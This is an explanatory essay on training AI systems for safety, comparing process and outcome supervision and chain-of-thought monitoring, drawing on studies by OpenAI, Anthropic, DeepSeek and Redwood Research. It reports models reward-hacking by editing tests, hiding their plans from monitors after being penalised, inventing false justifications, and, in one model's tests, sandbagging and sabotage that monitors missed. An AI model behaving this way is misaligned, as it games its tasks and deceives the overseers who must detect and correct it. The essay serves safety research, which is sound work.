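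*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used automatic step labels of this kind to train a **process reward model**, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. RL on those scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Also using the scores to choose among several finished answers raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5% respectively.

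The method is inexpensive and it works, but it reintroduces outcome pressure. In the bug-fix example, eight continuations from the weak test at step 6 would mostly pass all the tests, so the weakness that makes that test a hack would also earn it a high step score. This is why MONA excludes approval that depends on actual results.

A method's name does not show which kind of score it uses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that a process reward model is a way of learning a reward, and that the data need not contain judgements of steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, AlphaMath, that derives its step scores entirely from final results. Even human scores can depend on outcomes, because a person rating a step may judge it by how it turned out.

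### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 7,118 GSM8K problems and tested it on another 1,319. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake. Human annotators checked the reasoning in 200 solutions per model.

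For process supervision, the researchers trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. They also trained two reward models. The outcome-labelled reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The process-labelled reward model was trained on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first serious mistake. Developers can use either reward model to choose the best of the 96 solutions, or as the reward in RL.

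| Training method | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-labelled reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process-labelled reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome-labelled reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
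| Imitation, then RL on outcome-labelled scores | Outcome-labelled reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on process-labelled scores | Process-labelled reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding right answers gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating people and needed far less labelling, one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right answer of 12.

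The trace error rates are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators marked it, and rises to 31.7% if it counts when either did. The corresponding range for imitation is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

Surprisingly, the outcome-labelled reward model's scores matched human judgements of steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be special to maths, where bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer. In other areas, bad conduct can produce good results. For example, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied. The safety argument concerns tasks like this, where the two approaches differ much more than they do in the maths experiments.

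In the last row of the table, the researchers also treated each step as its own episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. This combined step judgements with a one-step horizon more than two years before MONA, and its final-answer error was only 0.2 points higher than with RL on outcome-labelled scores. However, the problems were short, and the annotators saw a correct solution and the model's whole attempt before marking its mistakes, so they knew how each attempt ended.

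*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, compared the labels more directly. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per MATH problem from a small model and trained several reward models on the same solutions, changing only the labels. The labels came from a large process reward model judging every step, from the same model judging whole solutions, or from an automatic check of the final answers. The step labels gave the best results at every amount of data.

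Checking final answers did worst, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers think MATH exaggerates this problem, so they consider the large model's judgement of whole solutions the fairer comparison. Step labels still beat that method. The project also produced PRM800K, a large and widely used collection of solution steps that people marked as correct or incorrect.

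Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among finished solutions, so a mistake by the reward model leads to one bad choice. In RL, each update makes whatever scored well more common, including attempts that scored well by mistake. The success of step labels at choosing solutions therefore doesn't show that they are safe to train against. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) also raises the question of whether supervision that works in maths, where steps are clear and errors fairly unambiguous, will carry over to fields such as medicine, law and biology.

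### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also thought that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and would require an additional process to retrain the scorer.

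These are a developer's reasons for abandoning an approach, not the results of a controlled comparison. But DeepSeek had a good alternative. It trained R1-Zero with RL alone, using rewards from simple rules that checked the answer and the format. The finished R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek still found that rewarding results was not enough. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of more conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. It is a small process reward because it depends on how the model reasons, not on its answer. Rewarding reasoning text can also have harmful side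 effects, such as teaching a model to hide what it is doing.

Zheng and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to DeepSeek's about hacking. They compare hand-written rules, outcome reward models and process reward models on six criteria, and rate outcome models the hardest to hack. They consider process models vulnerable to padding, where a model earns reward by writing long steps with little content. As evidence, they report that the standard deviation of length in PRM800K is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions.

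This evidence is indirect because it describes the data, not what a model does when trained on the scores. Zheng and colleagues also attribute the strength of outcome models to their reliance on verified correct answers. Such answers are available for a maths problem with a known answer, but not for the bug fix, where the agent writes one of the tests, or for a business adviser, whose good year may owe more to luck than to its advice.

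In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its only reward was the product of the scores that a process reward model gave to the steps of each solution. The model solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% when the reward depended on the final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two results were nearly equal, at 92.0% and 92.3%.

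A second process reward model also scored the solutions to difficult problems, to check whether the higher step scores meant better reasoning. The model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the reward model it had trained on but only 0.03 from the second, so it had learned to write solutions that one particular scorer rated highly. One of its solutions follows a neat numbered format and works through plausible steps, but contains a basic error and gives the wrong answer.

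### When rewarding steps helps

Step scores still have an advantage when a model almost never succeeds. Many developers use a training method called GRPO, in which the model attempts a problem several times and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about 92% of the time. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of a harder set.

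VeriGate uses step scores only for problems where every attempt fails. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the final answer alone decides the reward. On MATH problems, the small model got 41.6% with this rule, 34.0% with step scores used everywhere and 39.8% with ordinary outcome rewards.

Some of the reported averages look large even though the gains are modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 12% for the larger model, which matches the average of its relative gains on six tests. More than two-thirds of that figure comes from one test, a set of 30 competition problems, where the model went from solving two to three. It did not improve on GSM8K.

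VeriGate also credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, because a step that looks good may not lead to further progress. This improved accuracy over crediting each step with its own score alone. Including later scores makes this a process-based reward with a long horizon, so multi-step reward hacking is still possible.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a larger benefit from step rewards on GSM8K with a model of only half a billion parameters. The process reward was the proportion of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

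| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning, in a sample of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

The model rewarded only for its steps got the most answers right, but its reasoning was the least valid. This contradicts the abstract, which credits the process reward with more valid steps. The model's solutions were also the most padded, with duplicated steps and contradictions. Rewarding matched calculations taught it to include the right calculations, but not necessarily to reason well. Each figure comes from a single training run, and GPT-4o judged the types of error, so small differences mean little. A version with 10% of the reward on steps and 90% on the answer scored 49.3%, worse than rewarding the answer alone. The researchers suspect the two signals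 conflicted.

Uesato and colleagues found the reverse. Rewarding outcomes mainly harmed the reasoning and hardly affected the answers. Their process supervision used people's judgements and solutions, and their model was much larger. The label "process supervision" seems to matter less than what the step reward measures and how often the model would succeed without it.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, worked out when step rewards lead to the same behaviour as outcome rewards. They prove that a model which maximises its total step reward is sure to maximise the expected final result only if, at each point in the task, every action that gives the highest total step reward also gives the highest expected final result. Step scores that each look sensible can therefore still favour a worse action when added together.

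Potential-based shaping is one way to satisfy the condition. The developer chooses a number for each situation, such as an estimate of progress, and rewards each step by how much the number changes. Suppose progress on the bug fix starts at 0, reaches 0.3 after the agent writes a test and 0.8 after it edits the code, and the developer resets it to 0 at the end. The changes are +0.3, +0.5 and −0.8, which add up to 0. The changes along any other route also add up to 0, because every route starts and ends at 0. The extra rewards can help the agent learn sooner which steps are promising, but they do not change which complete route scores best.

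Wu and colleagues tested the result on a game in which an agent tries to identify a hidden target and can pay for noisy clues from several tools before it answers. The best strategy for this game can be computed exactly, and agents trained on the final result learned something close to it. Agents rewarded only for the immediate information from each clue learned a short-sighted rule, valuing a clue by its effect on the next guess. The researchers then gave each step increasing credit for later progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Behaviour switched from the short-sighted rule to the best strategy between 0.5 and 0.7, and the step rewards fully met the condition only above about 0.9. These thresholds would be different elsewhere, because the tasks were small and the researchers wrote the scoring rules by hand.

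A developer wants this condition to hold when the final result is a trustworthy measure. When it is not, the condition also preserves the incentive to hack. In the bug fix, writing the weak test at step 6 may give the best chance of passing the tests, and shaped rewards that meet the condition would keep the incentive to write it. A reviewer who gives a thorough test a higher score deliberately breaks the condition. Process supervision can prevent a hack only by favouring actions that lead to a lower measured result.

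Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome rewards for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process rewards for the rest. This rule fits most of the evidence here. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem, so DeepSeek's choice was reasonable, and the survey's ranking holds for maths. Ought's arguments are mostly about different tasks, namely forecasts and policies that nobody can check in time.

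Uesato and colleagues also make a version of the safety argument for short horizons. They argue that an assistant whose actions are rated one at a time gains nothing by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A developer could instead penalize such manipulation, but only when someone detects it.

Experience with process reward models weakens this argument in one respect. If models can exploit a scorer in maths, they could presumably exploit one in policy advice too. Agrawal and colleagues could see the problem because they had right answers and a second scorer to compare with, but a task without checkable outcomes offers no right answers. A developer who wanted process supervision for such tasks would need people to keep judging fresh samples of work and would have to retrain the scorer regularly, which is the expense DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

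### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that an AI trained this way could be nearly useless on hard tasks, even with a perfect reviewer. He is criticizing the version proposed by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk. In that version, the AI thinks inside a sealed environment for up to a set maximum time and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Auditors sometimes examine a proposal before anyone carries it out, and their rating trains only the thinking since the previous step.

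Byrnes initially disliked the name because the printed steps look like a process, but from the AI's side each step is itself an outcome of thinking that nobody can see. He came to accept that the method achieves a narrower aim. Training that never rewards an AI for what its actions did in the world cannot gradually reinforce small, unnoticed acts of gaining power.

The first drawback Byrnes describes is lost context. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The auditor hasn't been doing the project and can't tell whether the question matters. She has to pick out a good proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones, because the AI cares only about her rating, not whether the aeroplane flies. Byrnes thinks she could do this reliably only by repeating much of the project herself.

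The method also makes it difficult to reward honest requests for information. If the AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225, the auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure. She knows only whether she is unsure herself. Training therefore favours requests that would seem useful to someone in the auditor's position, whereas a human researcher asks about what they don't know. Byrnes adds that the AI would never act for reasons its auditors can't follow.

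Byrnes is thinking of the brain-like AI he expects in future, and says that his objection may not apply to language models. He thinks process supervision may not make current systems less capable, and may even make them more capable. He also worries that his complaints have good answers he didn't look for hard enough. He credits most of the safety in plans like Karnofsky's to imitation of human text, not process supervision, and argues that long stretches of unseen thinking undermine that safety.

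One answer is that judging work is easier than doing it. An AI trained to produce whatever its reviewer rates highest can surpass the reviewer, just as an editor can recognise a better story than they could write. This helps when a reviewer can judge the finished work, but it is less convincing in the bolt supplier example, where judging the step takes nearly as much knowledge as proposing it.

Ought instead wants to divide a project until each piece makes sense without the rest, so that a reviewer needs little context for any one piece. It also wants to limit how much unseen computation goes into each piece, whereas Karnofsky's time limit could still allow hours of it. Byrnes agrees that an AI that thinks only briefly between steps would worry him less, but doubts that it could accomplish much. Uesato and colleagues accept that process supervision needs better human understanding to compete,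 and suggest that AI assistants could help reviewers, for example by debating the merits of a step. Nobody has run these methods on a project as long as designing an aeroplane, so it is unclear how much they would reduce the work of reviewing.

An AI trained this way would still have an incentive to impress its auditors, so it would learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky replies that this is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees. Karnofsky also thinks a process-supervised AI is noticeably less likely to develop dangerous goals by accident than an outcome-trained AI is to acquire them through reward. Byrnes disagrees because an AI needs expectations about the future to predict its auditors' opinions, so he expects it to end up with some desires about the future as well.

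### The pull towards outcomes

Ought recognized that competition might defeat its proposal. A developer with a well-divided system can almost always improve one overall measure by adjusting all the parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. By 2022, computer vision and language processing had both moved to this kind of joint optimization. Ought suggested that a process-based system could avoid it by having one component review every proposed change and reject those that would blur another component's role, but acknowledged that this would protect only individual systems.

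A commenter on the essay asked why anyone running such a system would include that rule, given the pressure to improve results, but thought process-based systems might win for a commercial reason. A company building a robot arm could train one large network for the whole job, or join a general vision network to a general movement network. The second option is probably much cheaper, because many other products can share the cost of training the general parts. Another participant added that a system tuned only on results may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which gives its owners a practical reason to understand how it works.

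Ought intended to apply its ideas in Elicit, an AI research assistant for tasks such as reviewing scientific papers. Its essay predicted that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to process supervision for the most important uses, as long as the methods were ready by then.

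## Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

Process supervision needs a reviewer who can read a model's steps, and a reasoning model writes most of its steps in its chain of thought. Many safety researchers nonetheless advise against grading that text, because a model rewarded for its reasoning can learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

### How a grade can spoil the evidence

Suppose that before step 6 of the bug fix, the agent writes in its chain of thought that a test which checks only for a crash will be easy to pass later. It then writes that test. The test alone just looks short, but the reasoning shows why the agent wrote it that way. A developer could grade the reasoning and penalize this passage, or leave the reward unchanged and have a monitor, usually another language model, read the reasoning and report the passage to a person.

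Penalizing suspicious reasoning in the chain of thought makes it less useful for monitoring. An agent marked down for planning to write a weak test can avoid the penalty by writing a thorough test, or by writing the weak test without mentioning why. Suppose hacking always earns 1, honest work earns 1 in 60% of attempts, and suspicious reasoning carries a 0.5 penalty. Hacking openly then earns 0.5, honest work averages 0.6, and hacking without revealing it in the reasoning earns 1.

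| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks and explains the hack in its reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hacks and leaves the plan out of its reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first the penalty does what the developer wants, because honest work now earns more reward than open hacking. But if the agent ever hacks without revealing it in its chain of thought, training reinforces that behavior, and the monitor can no longer detect the hacking.

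Both sides want reasoning that people can follow. Ought wanted to limit the unseen computation behind each piece of work, and supporters of monitoring also want as little hidden reasoning as possible. The two sides disagree about whether a reader's judgment of a model's reasoning should be used in training.

Monitoring depends on monitorability, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* as whether a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. This can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. The reasoning doesn't have to include every step, however. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work.

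Ungraded reasoning can mislead too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025, in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often made up false justifications for them. The reward was for the answer, so models can hide a shortcut even when no grader reads their reasoning. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model does not mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

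### OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning monitor

The main evidence that grading teaches concealment comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI studied a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini during its RL training. In each task, the agent was given a partly finished program and told to make all its tests pass. It alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file. The monitor was GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before answering.

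A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning as well as its actions caught far more attempts to subvert the tests than one that saw only the actions. The agent often stated its plans outright, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". According to *CoT Monitoring*, the paper behind the study, the agent was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, so a weaker model was successfully monitoring a stronger one. During the run the agent also found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. Staff noticed each one and patched the environments without rewarding or penalising the reasoning, and hacking fell.

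The researchers then trained one agent as before and gave another a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The penalised agent cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In one example, the penalised agent reasoned through several plausible causes of a bug, then edited a test so that it would pass whatever the program did.

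A developer who cared only about the rate of cheating would choose the penalty. OpenAI thought the small gain in performance might not be worth losing an effective way to catch cheating. The experiment probably makes hiding look easier than it would be in practice, because the monitor used for the penalty read only the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor that also saw the edited test might have caught the agent.

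OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning of frontier models. Light pressure could produce models that were both more capable and better behaved, but a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. For companies that do not want to show users raw reasoning, OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean it up, which avoids training the original model to write differently.

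*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint position paper by Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, followed in July 2025. They call reasoning in human language a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. They accept that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other methods. Their advice to developers is milder than OpenAI's, asking them to consider how their decisions, including those about a model's architecture and rewards, affect monitorability.

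### What a developer can still grade

Process supervision and monitoring can coexist if the reviewer grades what the agent does and only the monitor reads the private reasoning. MONA fits this arrangement easily, because at step 6 the overseer can score the test without seeing how the agent arrived at it. The overseer can also ask for a written plan or explanation and grade that, because the agent writes it for a reader. The monitor can then compare the explanation with the private reasoning. If the agent says that a short test is enough but privately reasons that the short test will be easier to pass, a person can investigate.

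Leaving the chain of thought ungraded is harder when the reasoning is the thing being graded. Process reward models for maths score the steps of a solution, and in the early experiments those steps were the only reasoning the model wrote. A developer could have a newer model think privately and then write out a full solution for grading. The reviewer would then see a polished account rather than the reasoning that produced the answer, which is a drawback for people like Byrnes, who worry about long stretches of thinking that no reviewer has judged.

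Separating the reasoning from the output also doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. RL on a model's outputs can change its chain of thought as well, an effect Redwood Research calls spillover. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that spillover is a large part of why Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where graders see it.

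Limiting how far a model may drift from an imitator, one way to keep imitation dominant, can also interfere with monitoring. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during RL. By the end of training, the model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without a KL penalty, which is a limit of this kind, but not in the run with one. One possible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such sentences. The result comes from two runs, and the researchers describe the work as a small set of follow-up experiments.

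Choosing among finished models can also put pressure on their reasoning. A company that discards every version whose reasoning mentions hacking favours versions that hack silently, along with versions that don't hack, even if it never grades the reasoning. Patching a faulty task, as OpenAI did in 2025, is safer because it removes the opportunity to cheat for every version.

Some pressure on reasoning may help monitoring, as DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language probably does. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information,

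I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning C, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the bug-fixing agent writes a weak test in half of its attempts, the uncertainty about which kind of test it will write is 1 bit. Reasoning that always makes the choice clear removes the whole bit, whereas reasoning that reads the same either way removes none. This reward needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad thoughts, so a hack that the agent describes openly costs it nothing.

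Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. In principle, a model could satisfy the formula with a private code that is informative but unreadable. The monitors' improved results suggest that this did not happen in the tests, but much longer training would give a model more opportunity to develop such a code.

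### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

A rule against grading reasoning works only if a developer follows it in every training environment. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A commenter on Redwood Research's post quotes a statement, apparently Anthropic's, that the error was confined to office tasks, tasks in which the model uses a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments.

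An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood Research argues that a company that had already found one such error should have changed its process enough to catch the next. Inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have been enough. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones all look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly miss the smaller error, since at a rate of 0.01% it would find an exposed episode at most about 1% of the time. Redwood therefore also suggests an automatic test in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a sample of transcripts and checks whether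 the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

Redwood's larger worry is that companies will hand more of AI development to AI systems, which it expects to miss errors like these. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring reasoning, so the lapses are weak evidence about how carefully Anthropic handles the safety measures it considers central. Redwood also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors and OpenAI for apparently avoiding them.

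OpenAI then discovered that it had made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect reward signals that depend on reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written after OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings, states that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (full records of attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

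OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done no substantial harm, mainly because graders that saw the reasoning gave rewards that were hard to distinguish from those of graders that didn't. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning during various amounts of RL and found that various features of the text did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

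### How much OpenAI's evidence rules out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

The comparison of graders has limited precision. Two graders with slightly different instructions and no access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time, for example, so the comparison could miss a grader that changed 1% of its scores because of the reasoning. Even a 1% effect could matter because frontier training runs are very large. Redwood supposes that a run might involve ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader handled 1.5% of them and the reasoning swayed 1% of its scores, training would have put pressure on 1.5 billion tokens. Only people inside OpenAI know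 the real scale, which is commercially sensitive.

The monitorability score also has limits. In one type of test used to calculate it, Guan and colleagues run a model on the same problem 30 times with some intervention, such as a hint towards a wrong answer, and 30 times without. If the intervention makes a behaviour more common, a monitor reading the reasoning should be able to detect that behaviour. If the intervention changes nothing, the score means little because there is no behaviour for the monitor to find. In an earlier analysis, one test seemed to show monitorability falling late in a frontier RL run. The researchers later traced the drop to chance differences on problems where the model was not underperforming on purpose. They now use part of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score.

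Redwood gives an example of damage that neither check would show. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. About 15 in every million trajectories would be penalized. The model might stop mentioning the goal without any change in the score or in how readable the rest of its reasoning was. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. OpenAI staff told him they thought the example unlikely but could not share why.

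In that case, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because the model would need to reason about the action. But people would lose the early sign that it had the goal, and later models trained on its outputs might also leave such goals unmentioned. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments on rare statements like these, which training may change faster or slower than the features OpenAI studied.

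In its review, Redwood also warns activists and companies against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks training on earlier models' outputs and spillover from graded answers could plausibly matter more than the small share of trajectories that OpenAI graded by mistake.

### Why monitorability is falling anyway

Guan and colleagues set out OpenAI's policy in April 2026. The company aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, and promises to report monitorability in the safety documents for new reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its strategy. The evidence at that point was fairly encouraging, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that RL at the scale then in use had done little harm to monitorability.

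Another measure, controllability, is whether a model can change its reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A model that can't do this would probably struggle to hide a plan. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. RL with verifiable rewards made models much worse at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI called the models' limited control over their reasoning reassuring.

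Six months later it had largely gone. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.3%, because the earlier study found long reasoning harder to control, but the rise across the three models is steep.

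OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, states that monitorability had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol and that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, only actions.

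OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop may well reflect better conduct, but if the flags depend partly on what the reasoning reveals, a model that writes down less of its reasoning would also be flagged less often.

Grading doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) found that models could do more without writing any reasoning when pretraining had made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes had the same effect. RL and training on model-written data could increase controllability, which for RL is the opposite of the March result. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect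 models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Monitorability could therefore fall even if a developer never grades the reasoning.

Architecture was already in dispute when Astra appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, networks that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation between one written token and the next. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

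Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK's AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. A persuasive rationale may have led the monitor to excuse actions it would otherwise have questioned, and AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, so AISI could not check whether another company's monitor would have done better.

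OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but it concludes in its overview that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. It is investigating monitors that use a network's internal signals instead of its text. Developers would face the same choice about whether to train against those signals, and Redwood Research expects that doing so would make them less informative too.

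## What the constraints cost in capability

In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, leaving the chain of thought ungraded sacrificed only a small gain in performance. The three training proposals require a larger sacrifice, because each limits something that developers use to improve models. A model trained under one of them may miss good strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance, and it may learn less from results. A person or another model may have to judge every step, and rivals without the constraint may get ahead.

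| Cost | Short horizons | Mostly imitation | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good strategies nobody would approve | Lost unless the overseer foresees their value | Rare, because people rarely use them | Lost unless the reviewer sees their value |
| Weaker learning from results | Clear losses in small models, none yet measured on long tasks with approval added | 25 to 46 points on one agent benchmark | From almost nothing to 40 points in school maths, depending on the model and scorer |
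| Judging every step | 30 judgements per 30-step episode, if approval replaces later rewards | None | 30 judgements per 30-step episode |
| Time lost to rivals | No estimate | Perhaps 2 to 10 months | No estimate |

Researchers have directly measured only the loss from learning less from results, mostly in small models. The number of judgements comes from simple arithmetic, and the figures for lost time come from a rough calculation using published scaling estimates. The claims about lost strategies are based on argument. No public experiment appears to have measured how much any of the three constraints reduces capability at frontier scale.

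### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less reward than one trained with ordinary RL "almost by definition", since it does not optimise total reward. They illustrate the loss with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players until they recognised it as brilliant after the game. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have marked it down, and training would have steered the program towards moves the overseer understood.

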